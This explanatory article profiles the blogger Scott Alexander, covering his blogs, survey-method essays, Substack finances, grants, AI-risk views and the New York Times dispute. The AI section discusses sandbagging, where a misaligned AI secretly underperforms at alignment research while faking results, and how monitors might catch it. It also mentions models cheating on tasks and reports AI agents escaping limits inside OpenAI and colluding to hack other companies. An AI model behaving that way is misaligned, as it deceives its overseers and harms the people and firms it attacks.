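Slate Star Codex became the diaspora's main blog largely because Alexander wrote prolifically, on almost any subject, for people who had never read the Sequences. The EA Forum's reference page *Scott Alexander* dates his first post to 12 February 2013, a day earlier than some chronologies do. The blog's name is an imperfect anagram of his pen name. When he deleted the site in June 2020, it held 1,557 posts, or about four a week for more than seven years. He wrote most of them outside his working hours as a psychiatrist. Many were only lists of links or open threads, but Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2020), in the New Yorker, still put the archive at several million words and the readers' comments at no fewer.

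Astral Codex Ten follows the same pattern. Its *Sitemap* (2026) lists nearly seventy posts between January and April 2026, of which about thirty are open threads and around ten are about AI. The rest cover subjects such as crime statistics, the philosopher John Rawls and a supposed Buddhist miracle.

### How Alexander works

In a typical long post, Alexander takes a disputed question, reads the studies on it, explains what they measured and where they conflict, and then says what he believes and how confident he is. Some of these reviews are labelled "Much More Than You Wanted To Know". In one, from 23 March 2020, he reviewed the medical literature on face masks while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was still telling the general public not to wear them. He concluded that masks probably protected ordinary people under some conditions. The agency reversed its advice eleven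 days later.

One correct call doesn't show that a writer is reliable, and Alexander, a psychiatrist, has no referee to catch a study he missed when he reviews papers on epidemiology. He tries to make up for this by showing readers how far to trust him. Some posts open with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident he is in what follows. He also publishes corrections and makes predictions that readers can check. When he returned in January 2021 with *Still Alive*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, he promised to grade his old forecasts about Donald Trump in public so that readers could "raise or lower your opinion of me as appropriate".

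He also reprints the best replies in posts called "Highlights From The Comments". These partly address a common complaint from the Slate Star Codex years, that good objections went unnoticed in the comments below his essays, though he still chooses which objections to reprint. A yearly book review contest addresses another old complaint, that newcomers to his blog could only comment. Readers send in reviews, he publishes the finalists on the blog, and readers vote for a winner.

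Alexander's fiction attracted readers who had no interest in literature reviews. He serialised a novel, *Unsong*, online, and his short story "Sort By Controversial" is the source of the internet term "scissor statement", which means a claim that one group finds obviously true and another obviously false, so that arguing about it turns them against each other.

### "Lizardman's Constant Is 4%"

*Lizardman's Constant Is 4%*, a short Slate Star Codex post from April 2013, shows how Alexander turns a joke into a point about method. He starts with an online psychology study he had helped to run, in which more than one person gave their nationality as "Martian". He then discusses a Public Policy Polling telephone poll in which 4% of American respondents said that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world.

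Alexander doubted that 4% of Americans believed this. Some would have pressed the wrong key or gone along with a pollster who sounded serious, and a few would have said yes for fun or out of anger at being called at dinner time. He wished pollsters would ask a control question too absurd for anyone to believe, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, and subtract the share who said yes from the results for other questions.

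The same poll had found that 13% of Americans thought Obama was the Antichrist. Subtracting 4% leaves 9% who gave that answer more or less sincerely. Five percent of Obama's own voters had also called him the Antichrist, which Alexander took as some support for subtracting about that much. He suspected that many of the remaining 9% were expressing dislike of Obama rather than a belief about his place in the Book of Revelation.

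The problem gets worse as the belief gets rarer. Suppose 1% of people really hold a belief and another 4% say they do for some other reason. A poll will show 5%, and four out of five apparent believers won't actually believe it. Anything else the pollster learns about this group will mostly describe people who were joking or pressed the wrong key.

Alexander thought this might have happened in a study by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, who had asked climate blogs on both sides to link to a survey. They reported that people who rejected climate science were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories, such as that NASA faked the moon landing. But few sceptical blogs posted the link, so few sceptics answered. Critics who reanalysed the data found that almost all of the association came from a tiny number of respondents, most of whom had given the most extreme answer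 to every question. Alexander suspected that these were people who accepted climate science and were posing as sceptics to make them look stupid. He thought the critics' case was very strong, but he asked somebody else to check it, and he still guessed that the association was real. He concluded that polls are only weak evidence about very unpopular beliefs.

The conclusion is sound, but the "constant" in the title varies between surveys, so subtracting 4% from every poll result would often be wrong. The 2016 diaspora survey tested for false answers by listing a fake blog, and only two people fell for it. Volunteers working through a long questionnaire are evidently more careful than strangers interrupted by a phone poll.

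In the first reply to the post, a commenter called sixes_and_sevens described a kind of error that Alexander had left out. The commenter had once asked two groups of about twenty people whether they preferred the word "apple" or the word "carrot". The first group answered readily, and most chose "carrot". The second group could also answer that they were incapable of having arbitrary preferences about words, and most did. The list of options had changed what people reported about themselves, even though none of them were joking or careless.

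Researchers had already studied the problem under names such as "mischievous responders", but Alexander's name for it, the "Lizardman constant", is easier to remember. *Lizardman Constant in Surveys*, on Gwern Branwen's site, collects later evidence under that name that a small share of survey answers is always junk. Much of the blog's influence has come through phrases that people keep using long after they have forgotten the posts.

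### Readers beyond the community

By late 2014 the blog already had about as much traffic as LessWrong. Slate Star Codex's *2014 SSC Survey Results* (2015) gives about 10,000 hits a day for that November, while LessWrong had averaged roughly 7,800 visits and 18,000 pageviews a day in October. "Hits" could mean either visits or pageviews, so the comparison is rough. The survey covered only readers who did not consider themselves part of LessWrong, and 649 answered. Their average age was 29, 85% were male, 88% were white, and only a third ever commented.

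Many newcomers arrived through Scott Alexander's essays on politics, a subject LessWrong's norms had discouraged. In "The Toxoplasma of Rage" (2014), he asked why the worst examples of a cause get the most attention. He argued that nobody proves their loyalty by agreeing with something everyone accepts, so activists show commitment by defending doubtful cases, which their opponents are equally keen to attack. That is why more people have heard of the animal rights group PETA, known for provocative stunts, than of the milder Vegan Outreach. His long 2013 rebuttal of neoreaction also reached outsiders, and mainstream journalists cited it as a guide to the movement.

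The term "grey tribe" comes from another 2014 essay, "I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup". Americans usually divide their country into red and blue, after the colours of the two main parties. Alexander described these as tribes that differ in food, hobbies and manners as much as in how they vote. He added a much smaller grey tribe for people like himself. In his description, its members hold libertarian views, don't believe in God, are annoyed that gay rights are even a question, drink the meal replacement Soylent, call American football "sportsball", read a lot of blogs and get very upset about government surveillance.

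People in Silicon Valley took up the label for their own mixture of opinions. The description requires no interest in Bayes' theorem or worry about AI, so a programmer who had never heard of LessWrong could recognise himself in it. It probably made many such readers feel that the blog was about them.

Some of those readers were powerful. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the blog to the New York Times as essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Correspondents who wanted to prove to Alexander that important people read his work most often named Paul Graham, the investor who co-founded the start-up programme Y Combinator. Han, who is no admirer, also credits rationalist writing as a genre with an outsized influence in Silicon Valley. The blog also drew people to other parts of the movement. In a 2017 survey of how effective altruists had first heard of effective altruism,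 Slate Star Codex came fourth, just ahead of the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Later audience figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. About 513,000 people read the June 2020 notice in which Alexander explained why he had taken the blog down, but that was a news event. He has put the blog's ordinary readership before the move to Substack at only "tens of thousands". By early 2024, Astral Codex Ten was gaining about 20,000 free subscribers a year.

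Readers also meet in person. For the spring 2026 round of "Meetups Everywhere", Alexander asked for volunteer organisers and published the times and places of their meetups in one list. Sam Kriss, who profiled him in Harper's that March, counted regular meetups in about two hundred cities.

### Subscriptions and grants

Slate Star Codex earned money from advertising and Patreon donations, and deleting it cost Alexander a five-digit sum. He also left his job during the dispute with the Times, so Substack's offer mattered more to him than it would have a year earlier. He explained how the offer had worked in *Warning: boring inside baseball post*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2021.

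Substack told him how much it thought he could earn from subscriptions in his first year. He refused to believe it. So the company offered to pay him a large share of the forecast in advance, in return for the same share of whatever his subscribers actually paid that year. Leaving aside Substack's usual fee, the arithmetic is:

income with the advance = share × forecast + (1 − share) × actual revenue

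Alexander gave neither the forecast nor the share, but an invented example shows how the deal shifts the risk. If the forecast is $100,000 and the share is 80%, the advance is $80,000. If subscribers then pay only $50,000, the writer gets the advance plus $10,000, which is $40,000 more than he would have had alone. If they pay $110,000, he gets the advance plus $22,000, which is $8,000 less. The advance protects the writer against a bad year, and Substack profits if its forecast was too low.

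The forecast for Alexander was slightly too low, so he would have earned a little more without the deal. The political commentator Matthew Yglesias gave up far more. He expected to keep $380,000 in his first year, but could have made $775,000 without the deal.

Alexander was answering critics who thought the advances were a trick. They said Substack secretly paid a few chosen writers, and everyone else saw those writers prosper and wrongly concluded that all the money came from readers. His figures and Yglesias's are strong evidence against this, because both men attracted more than enough subscribers to cover their advances. The figures don't show that an unknown writer could do the same, and Alexander warned that he had brought an audience built over ten years.

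A subscription to Astral Codex Ten costs $10 a month, or $2.50 for students and people who can't afford the full price. Subscribers get one or two extra articles a month and a weekly private open thread, but nearly everything else on the blog is free. Thousands of people signed up in January 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Subscription Drive + Free Unlocked Posts* (2023), and after the first year the number of subscribers fell by about 10% annually. Alexander partly blamed his own decision to have Substack remove its repeated pop-up requests for payment.

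In *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2024), Scott Alexander reported a net loss of about 500 paying subscribers over a year. If that was about 10% of them, he had around 5,000, and at full price they would bring in about $600,000 a year before fees. He called his income "embarrassingly large". By *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025), the losses seemed to be levelling off. His free readership grew throughout, so the fall in paid subscriptions is a poor measure of his reach.

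Since late 2021 Alexander has also given out money through ACX Grants, which funds projects that readers and others propose, with help from outside donors and evaluators. The first round drew 656 applications. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results* he admitted that he had turned down some projects because he couldn't find anyone qualified to judge them, and others because a reviewer feared that success would help terrorists, dictators or the people making AI more powerful. A second round followed in early 2024. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the third drew 654 applications, and that he could fund 42 of them, or about 6%.

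It is hard to tell how much good the grants have done. For *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, Alexander asked the first two groups of recipients what they had achieved and printed their own accounts. Many hadn't replied, some because his request had gone to their spam folders, and people whose projects failed have less reason to write back. In *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025* (2025), Alexander wrote that some earlier grantees had become valuable companies, and that the programme would now take a claim on future shares in some projects it funded, to pay for later rounds.

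### Relying on one writer

Alexander published almost nothing new from June 2020 until January 2021, although the old posts came back online in July, without comments. Readers kept talking, and in an update that autumn he praised the forum Data Secrets Lox for keeping the open threads going in his absence. But nobody took over the essays, which were what readers across the diaspora had in common.

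Scott Alexander's choices also have unusual influence when he is writing. He decides which scientific disputes tens of thousands of people hear about, which objections they see afterwards, and which of several hundred projects get money. He has no formal power over LessWrong or MIRI, and his readers argue with him constantly, but no editor or board can overrule him on his own blog. When strangers attacked him over the culture war thread, everyone who used it had to move.

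Kriss found the devotion of Alexander's readers alarming and funny. In his Harper's article, "Child's Play", he calls Alexander a titanic figure and reports that many fans consider him the most important intellectual alive, perhaps the only one people will remember in a thousand years. He jokes that Alexander could easily start a suicide cult, but describes the man he met as "almost comically gentle". If Kriss is right about both Alexander's influence and his gentleness, the community's safety from a bad leader has depended on Alexander's temperament.

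Kriss is not entirely reliable. In Velcro City's *Zohran’s nonbinary praetorians*, a blogger who enjoyed the article compared him to the gonzo journalist Hunter S. Thompson and found it very hard to tell how much he had fictionalised. Kriss's summary of rationalist belief, reproduced in Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026), is also wrong in places. He writes that rationalists want to abandon all existing ways of gaining knowledge and start again with Bayes' theorem, and that this led them to discover the danger from AI. But Alexander's best-known method is to read other people's published research, and Yudkowsky was worrying about AI years before the blogs existed.

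Alexander's own account supports Kriss on the readers' devotion. After he deleted the blog, readers emailed the Times to ask it not to publish its article, and he thought a few of them might have called him a national treasure. Others wrote to him, including a woman who said that his blog was how she coped after giving birth and that she needed him to start again before her next pregnancy. He wrote that he wanted to shake some of these readers and tell them it was only a blog, but that he would be a hypocrite, because he had been an "embarrassing fanboy" of Yudkowsky for years. LessWrong had once relied on Yudkowsky in much the same way. When Yudkowsky stopped posting there, its readers had Alexander to follow, and it isn't clear whom they would follow after him.

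## What has Scott Alexander argued about AI risk?

Scott Alexander has argued since 2014 that advanced AI could bring disaster, though he has never thought this certain. He first worried about competition in general, then about machines that follow orders too literally, and now mostly asks whether AI can help solve the alignment problem before it becomes too powerful to stop.

### "Meditations on Moloch"

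"Meditations on Moloch" appeared on Slate Star Codex in July 2014. Moloch is the god to whom the Canaanites supposedly sacrificed their children. Alexander borrowed the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and used it to describe how competition makes people give up things they all value, even though none of them wants the result.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If n farms have no filter, then:

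monthly profit with a filter = 700 − n

monthly profit without a filter = 1,000 − n

| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. Every owner has the same reason to switch off, and if they all do, they all earn nothing. Once more than 300 farms have stopped filtering, even the polluters earn less than they would if everyone filtered. No owner can fix this alone, because one who turns his filter back on loses another $299.

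The essay's larger argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people compete for one thing, such as profit or military strength, anyone who sacrifices some other value to get more of it gains an advantage.
2. Rivals must make the same sacrifice or lose. In the end nobody is ahead, and everyone has lost the thing they sacrificed.
3. Several things currently limit the damage, including spare resources, the physical limits of human bodies, the need to please customers and voters, and people's ability to make and enforce agreements. New technology weakens some of these.
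4. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could become powerful enough to end the competition for good. If it valued what people value, it could protect those things. If it didn't, the loss would be permanent.

Alexander concluded that very little matters as much as what the first superintelligence wants.

The fish farm story shows that decent people can produce a result they all hate, but not how often this happens. The owners in the story have no regulator and no way to punish a cheat, whereas the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many real communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation water for generations under rules they made themselves. There are only a few frontier AI companies, which should make agreement easier, but they work in secret, so they can't easily check whether their rivals are complying. Supporters of the position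 Alexander criticised in "Against SURA" (2026) want a company to stop even if it does so alone, which would leave it in a similar position to the one owner who keeps filtering.

Alexander's proposed solution is harder to defend than his account of the problem. A single power strong enough to end all competition would also be too strong for anyone to correct, and by 2026 he himself was listing an AI that serves a dictator among the ways humanity could lose its future.

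### The explainers of 2015 and 2016

In early 2015, people often dismissed worries about AI as coming from famous outsiders, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and said that people who worked on AI knew better. Alexander responded in "AI Researchers on AI Risk" (May 2015) by listing researchers who were worried, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He also thought that sceptics and believers differed mainly in emphasis, since both held that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research.

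A list like this refutes the claim that no experts are worried, but it doesn't show what share of them are, since Alexander chose the names. Surveys can estimate that share, and in 2017 he reviewed one by Katja Grace and colleagues. The researchers surveyed gave a median of about 45 years until machines could do every task better than people, but more than 120 years until machines could do every job. The two questions are nearly the same, so the wording alone changed the answer by decades.

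In his "Superintelligence FAQ" (2016), Alexander imagined someone ordering a superintelligence to cure cancer as effectively as possible. It kills everyone, because that eliminates cancer. He agreed that a superintelligence would know what the person meant, but argued that knowing this would not make it care. Similarly, people understand that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce, but they use contraception anyway.

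The contraception analogy is still a good reply to people who think intelligence guarantees good behaviour. The cancer story is less convincing now, because the machine in it receives one goal in words and pursues it literally, whereas developers have since built models that interpret ordinary requests sensibly most of the time.

### Why he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, takes the most pessimistic view. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Problem* that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Alexander had explained why he was less pessimistic in "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)" in March 2023, where he estimated the risk at about 33%. He thought the world would probably get AIs that were useful but not yet deadly, and that these could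 help with alignment research or at least frighten people into acting.

Alexander's fullest statement is *My AI Opinions*, a post from 11 June 2026 that defines each stage before giving odds on it. The post defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the point of no return as when people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

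| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| From AGI to AI obviously smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| From AGI to AI actually doing half of knowledge work | under 3 years | under 10 years | not given |
| From AGI to the point of no return | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

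These dates are later than his reputation suggests. His even-odds date for AGI is seven years after the one in the title of *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped to write. He calls the last row a "hand-wavey" combination of the others. He is also very unsure what will happen when AI does most AI research, and thinks progress could speed up enormously or stall for lack of computing power.

He then asks what the first AIs past the point of no return will want. If companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would give a 50% chance that these AIs would want to eliminate humanity. With the work companies actually do, he gives 20%. His main reason for the lower figure is an argument about which kind of AI comes first:

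1. There is some least intelligent AI that could solve the alignment problem.
2. It may be no smarter than the best human researchers, because developers could run millions of copies for the equivalent of centuries.
3. If it arrives before any AI that could take over, people can use it to make later systems safe.

An AI with the wrong goals might deliberately do alignment research badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Alexander replies that such an AI would have its own reason to want alignment solved, since otherwise its successor might not share its goals. It would therefore have to do the real research in secret while giving its developers a convincing fake, and he thinks lie detectors, rival AIs, or tools that read a model's internal workings might catch it.

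The third step is the weak point, because the argument doesn't establish which AI will come first. Alexander concedes that alignment may lag behind other skills, since it involves murky philosophical questions and companies train AI mostly on tasks with checkable answers. If one model acquires both abilities at about the same time, the plan would require people to trust it when they have the least reason to.

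He also takes some comfort from current models, which seem to him "surprisingly friendly". Developers can use a model's knowledge of human values in training by having it grade another AI's answers against written principles. Researchers have also found that training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. Alexander finds some hope in this result, though most people took it as a warning, because if "evil" is a single direction in which a model can be pushed, "good" may be another. But a model that has learned what good behaviour looks like may still abandon it when a task rewards something else, and he notes that many current AIs already cheat on their tasks.

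Extinction is not the only outcome he counts as a disaster. If the AIs leave humanity alive, he gives a further 30% chance that something else ruins its prospects for good, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Treating the 20% as the chance of extinction, the total is:

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44

Alexander, whom Yudkowsky's institute would consider an optimist, thinks the future is only slightly more likely than not to go well once AI passes the point of no return. Even this estimate depends on a hopeful view of how dictators would behave. He thinks a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have little reason to be cruel, but such a ruler would also have little reason to listen to anyone.

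### The exchange with Steven Pinker

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has criticised fears of superintelligence since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs. He praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever calling him names, but repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, joking that he had only proposed a debate because California law forbids duels.

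Pinker writes in his letter that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can't work out everything by thinking because it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that his argument doesn't need such a strong claim. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and later models will eventually surpass humans. He expects progress to level off at some point but sees no reason for it to stop just below human ability. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have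 found something similar in rats and primates. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

Alexander's predictions about AI have clearly held up better than Steven Pinker's. When the two argued in 2022, according to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. GPT-3 failed at sums like adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and they did. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander notes that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

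The evidence from *g* is weaker. Later models have more computing power and data than earlier ones, so separate skills would improve together even if they had nothing in common. Alexander's best answer is that some skills improved without anyone specifically training them.

Pinker's point about experiments also holds despite the reply. A brilliant machine would still have to wait for cells to grow and factories to be built, which limits how fast it could gain power. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that each of the usual claims about superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Alexander's sequence of GPTs is strong evidence about where AI is heading, but much weaker evidence about whether the remaining progress will take two years or thirty. People's chances of noticing and correcting a mistake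 depend heavily on how long it takes.

Pinker had already made much of the rest of his case in *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that fearful writers confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Evolution gave people both, he argued, but nobody has to build the second into a machine. In the 2022 debate he mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of the Alignment Forum's copy of that debate rightly complained that he had missed the argument. Rationalists expect a machine to seek power only because power helps with almost any goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence.

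Some of the rationalists' own readers reject the idea of instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a LessWrong post, Arepo (2026) argues that nobody has defined it clearly enough for it to predict anything, and that it is a poor model of how AI behaves. Pinker would have made a better case with this objection than with his joke about alpha males.

Pinker also argues that the standard disaster stories contradict themselves, since they need a machine clever enough to conquer the world but too stupid to understand an instruction. Alexander had already answered this in 2016 with the contraception analogy. Pinker can still claim some support, because *My AI Opinions* admits that language models seem to have grasped the complexity of human values, which people once feared would be impossible to teach.

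Pinker also trusted engineers to test what they build and make it safer as they go. Alexander accepts that companies do some of this, which is why he lowers his estimate from 50% to 20%. But he worries that, as with the fish farms, a company that tests for longer than its rivals may lose to them. Whether ordinary engineering is enough therefore depends partly on whether rules or agreements make everyone test, and the two men disagree less about this than their letters suggest. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, points out that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

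Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the extermination scene from *AI 2027* and reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI extinguishing humanity between one in five and one in three. But the lower figure, Alexander's 20%, is the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will *want* to eliminate people, and it assumes that AI reaches that point at all.

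Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. The economist Tim Harford makes a similar complaint in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), where he suggests that people who can't keep all the considerations in their heads make up a number. No record of past extinctions could show whether 20% is a good estimate. But readers can see from it that Alexander disagrees both with people who say 1% and with people who say 95%, which they couldn't learn from "I'm worried". He also tends to split the estimate into stages, so a critic can say which stage is wrong.

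### "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot"

Many people dismiss AI risk without considering arguments like Pinker's, because they think the warnings are a trick. Some say AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Others say the companies want to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October, Alexander (2026) calls all these stories "clearly false" and gives three lines of evidence.

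He begins with experts outside the companies, who he says are just as worried. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, began warning the public in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and isn't worried, the opposite of what the plot theory predicts. Others risked money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he stood to lose about $2 million in shares.

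This is good evidence that the fear did not start as company marketing, but it doesn't establish that outsiders are *just as* worried, because the survey figure he cites doesn't compare academics with company staff. Alexander also says that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, two sentences after saying that Hinton had quit his job at Google. And some of the people he cites are independent of the companies but not of Alexander's own circle. Kokotajlo, for example, co-wrote *AI 2027* with him.

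Some outsiders are uncommitted. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. Until recently, climate change had worried him more. He says he is no expert on AI, but thoughtful people like him, without a company or a movement behind them, may be less certain than Alexander's examples suggest.

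The second line of evidence is that company leaders were giving these warnings before they had companies. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, debated strategy on superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he spoke publicly about the danger of an arms race and hoped to persuade companies to cooperate. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

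Amodei is very unlikely to have invented a fear in 2013 to help a company he founded in 2021, which refutes the claim that the leaders made the danger up. The suspicion about regulation is harder to dismiss, because a sincere person can still prefer rules that suit his company. Testing that suspicion requires looking at how the proposed rules would affect smaller rivals, which old transcripts don't show.

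Finally, he argues that these would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots. That seems right about the advertising theory, since few businesses attract customers by announcing that their product may kill them. It is less convincing about regulation, where frightening legislators could work. But the people spreading the plot theory have interests too. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the idea that AI safety is a "psyop", and that many of them want AI left unregulated.

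### How his forecasts have done

Alexander's best forecast was that larger models would stop making the mistakes people laughed at in 2022. He bet a reader that by June 2025 an image model could correctly draw several complicated scenes, such as a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder. Three months after making the bet, he announced that he had won, but he retracted the claim after readers objected that the pictures didn't match the descriptions. Progress was slower than he had expected, but he won the bet with a newer model in 2025, before the deadline.

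Alexander's forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 has not yet been resolved. His *AI 2027* collaborators remain bolder. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they predicted an AI researcher as good as an AI company's own staff sometime in 2027. Employment figures won't settle Alexander's forecast quickly, because he expects a long delay between AI being able to do a job and actually doing it. If the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 is independent of the 25% chance that it takes over half of knowledge work within three years, the chance of both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%.

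Alexander did worse at predicting how AI would misbehave. In June 2026 he gave a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return. He meant an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the arrival of Covid. One of his reasons was that AI failures were still "bizarre and uncoordinated", like a model that mentions goblins too often. This was already out of date when he wrote it. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began escaping their limits inside OpenAI in May, and that by July groups of them were working together and hacking other companies. Alexander could hardly have known, because OpenAI didn't disclose this until the end of July. The incidents alarmed people who follow AI but didn't change daily life as the 2001 attacks and Covid did, so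 the warning shot he defined hasn't come.

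## What happened between the New York Times and Slate Star Codex?

In June 2020 Scott Alexander deleted Slate Star Codex because a New York Times reporter, Cade Metz, planned to print his full name. He returned seven months later with a new blog, where he gave his own full name, Scott Siskind. The Times published Metz's article about three weeks later. Nobody disputes this outline, and most of the uncertainty is about why the Times insisted on the name and whether it wrote a harsher article to punish him.

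### Metz's approach

Metz covered technology, and Aaronson, a prominent friend of the rationalists, trusted him. In *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, a post written the morning after the deletion, Aaronson says he knew Metz from Metz's reporting on Google's quantum computing experiment. In the preceding weeks, he had spent a couple of hours on the phone answering Metz's questions about the rationalist community. When word of the interviews spread, many rationalists panicked, expecting a hostile article. Aaronson told Alexander and others that Metz meant well and that everyone should talk to him.

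Alexander has given two dates for the beginning of the affair. In his 2021 statement, he said that he learned of the paper's interest in "early 2020", but in the post that replaced the blog, Alexander (2020) wrote that he had talked to the reporter only the week before. The earliest contacts anyone has dated are from 1 June, when Metz interviewed Jacob Falkovich, the blogger behind Putanumonit, according to a comment under Aaronson's post. Metz had therefore started work before 4 June, when Alexander published a post about the evils of newspaper paywalls. This undermines a popular theory that the Times was punishing Alexander for that post. Alexander also rejected the theory, writing in his return post on Astral Codex Ten that one of his own readers had admitted recommending the blog to a Times reporter.

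Alexander understood that the article would be mostly positive, describing the blog as a gathering place for people in technology and crediting it with being ahead on some aspects of the coronavirus. Only he has described this conversation in any detail, and he later wrote that he didn't know whether the pitch was true. Someone else whom Metz contacted on 1 June recalls a question about the rationalists' overlap with Silicon Valley and no mention of Slate Star Codex. The article the Times eventually published was closer to this second account.

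During the same conversation, Alexander says, Metz told him that he had discovered his surname and would print it.

### Alexander's reasons for objecting

Alexander's professional objection was that psychiatrists are supposed to be blank slates for their patients, who may otherwise respond to the doctor's private life instead of talking about their own. He recalls a teacher who kept a picture of his children in his office until a patient asked about them, then took it home that night and never displayed anything personal there again. Alexander's patients would have been able to read his opinions on almost everything, including psychiatry.

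He also feared for his safety and his job. He had received death threats, and a hostile reader had already tried to get his clinic to fire him. According to The Desk's *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity*, the deletion post originally quoted the reporter as responding to these concerns with "I have enemies too". Alexander removed the line the next day, and nobody else has confirmed the quote.

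An older experience made him more anxious. In the early 2010s he blogged under his real name, and an interviewer for the psychiatry job he most wanted found the blog and asked whether having one made him irresponsible. He didn't get that job or any other training post that year, and thought his medical career might be over. Before the next round he deleted the blog and started again under a pen name. He left some old material online under his full name so that a casual search would turn up that instead of his new writing.

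Alexander's pen name was a weak disguise because it consisted of his first and middle names. Metz later said he had found the surname in under five minutes. But Alexander was mainly concerned that a patient or employer who knew his real name might search for it and find the blog. Two readers tried this the day after the deletion and reported their results under Aaronson's post. One found the blog immediately and the other didn't.

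By January 2021 Alexander was more candid about how much he had at stake, admitting that none of his arguments was particularly strong and that anonymity mainly let him feel "safe and comfortable". He had ignored advice to play up the danger, partly because it would have been untrue. Since his admission weakens his own case, it is probably a better guide to his situation than the June post, which he wrote to stop an article.

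### Whether the Times had a rule

Alexander said Metz told him that Times policy required real names and that he couldn't change it. In the New Statesman article *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, Jackson (2020) reports that other people Metz had contacted remembered him giving a similar explanation, that his editor wouldn't run the story without the name.

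It is less clear whether the Times had a fixed rule. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander to explain the paper's standards, and he says they gave four different explanations. When The Desk asked whether Metz had consulted an editor, the paper's spokeswoman, Eileen Murphy, declined to say. She also declined to discuss future articles, but said that when the paper covers newsworthy or influential people, it aims to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can". She neither confirmed nor denied that it would print Alexander's surname.

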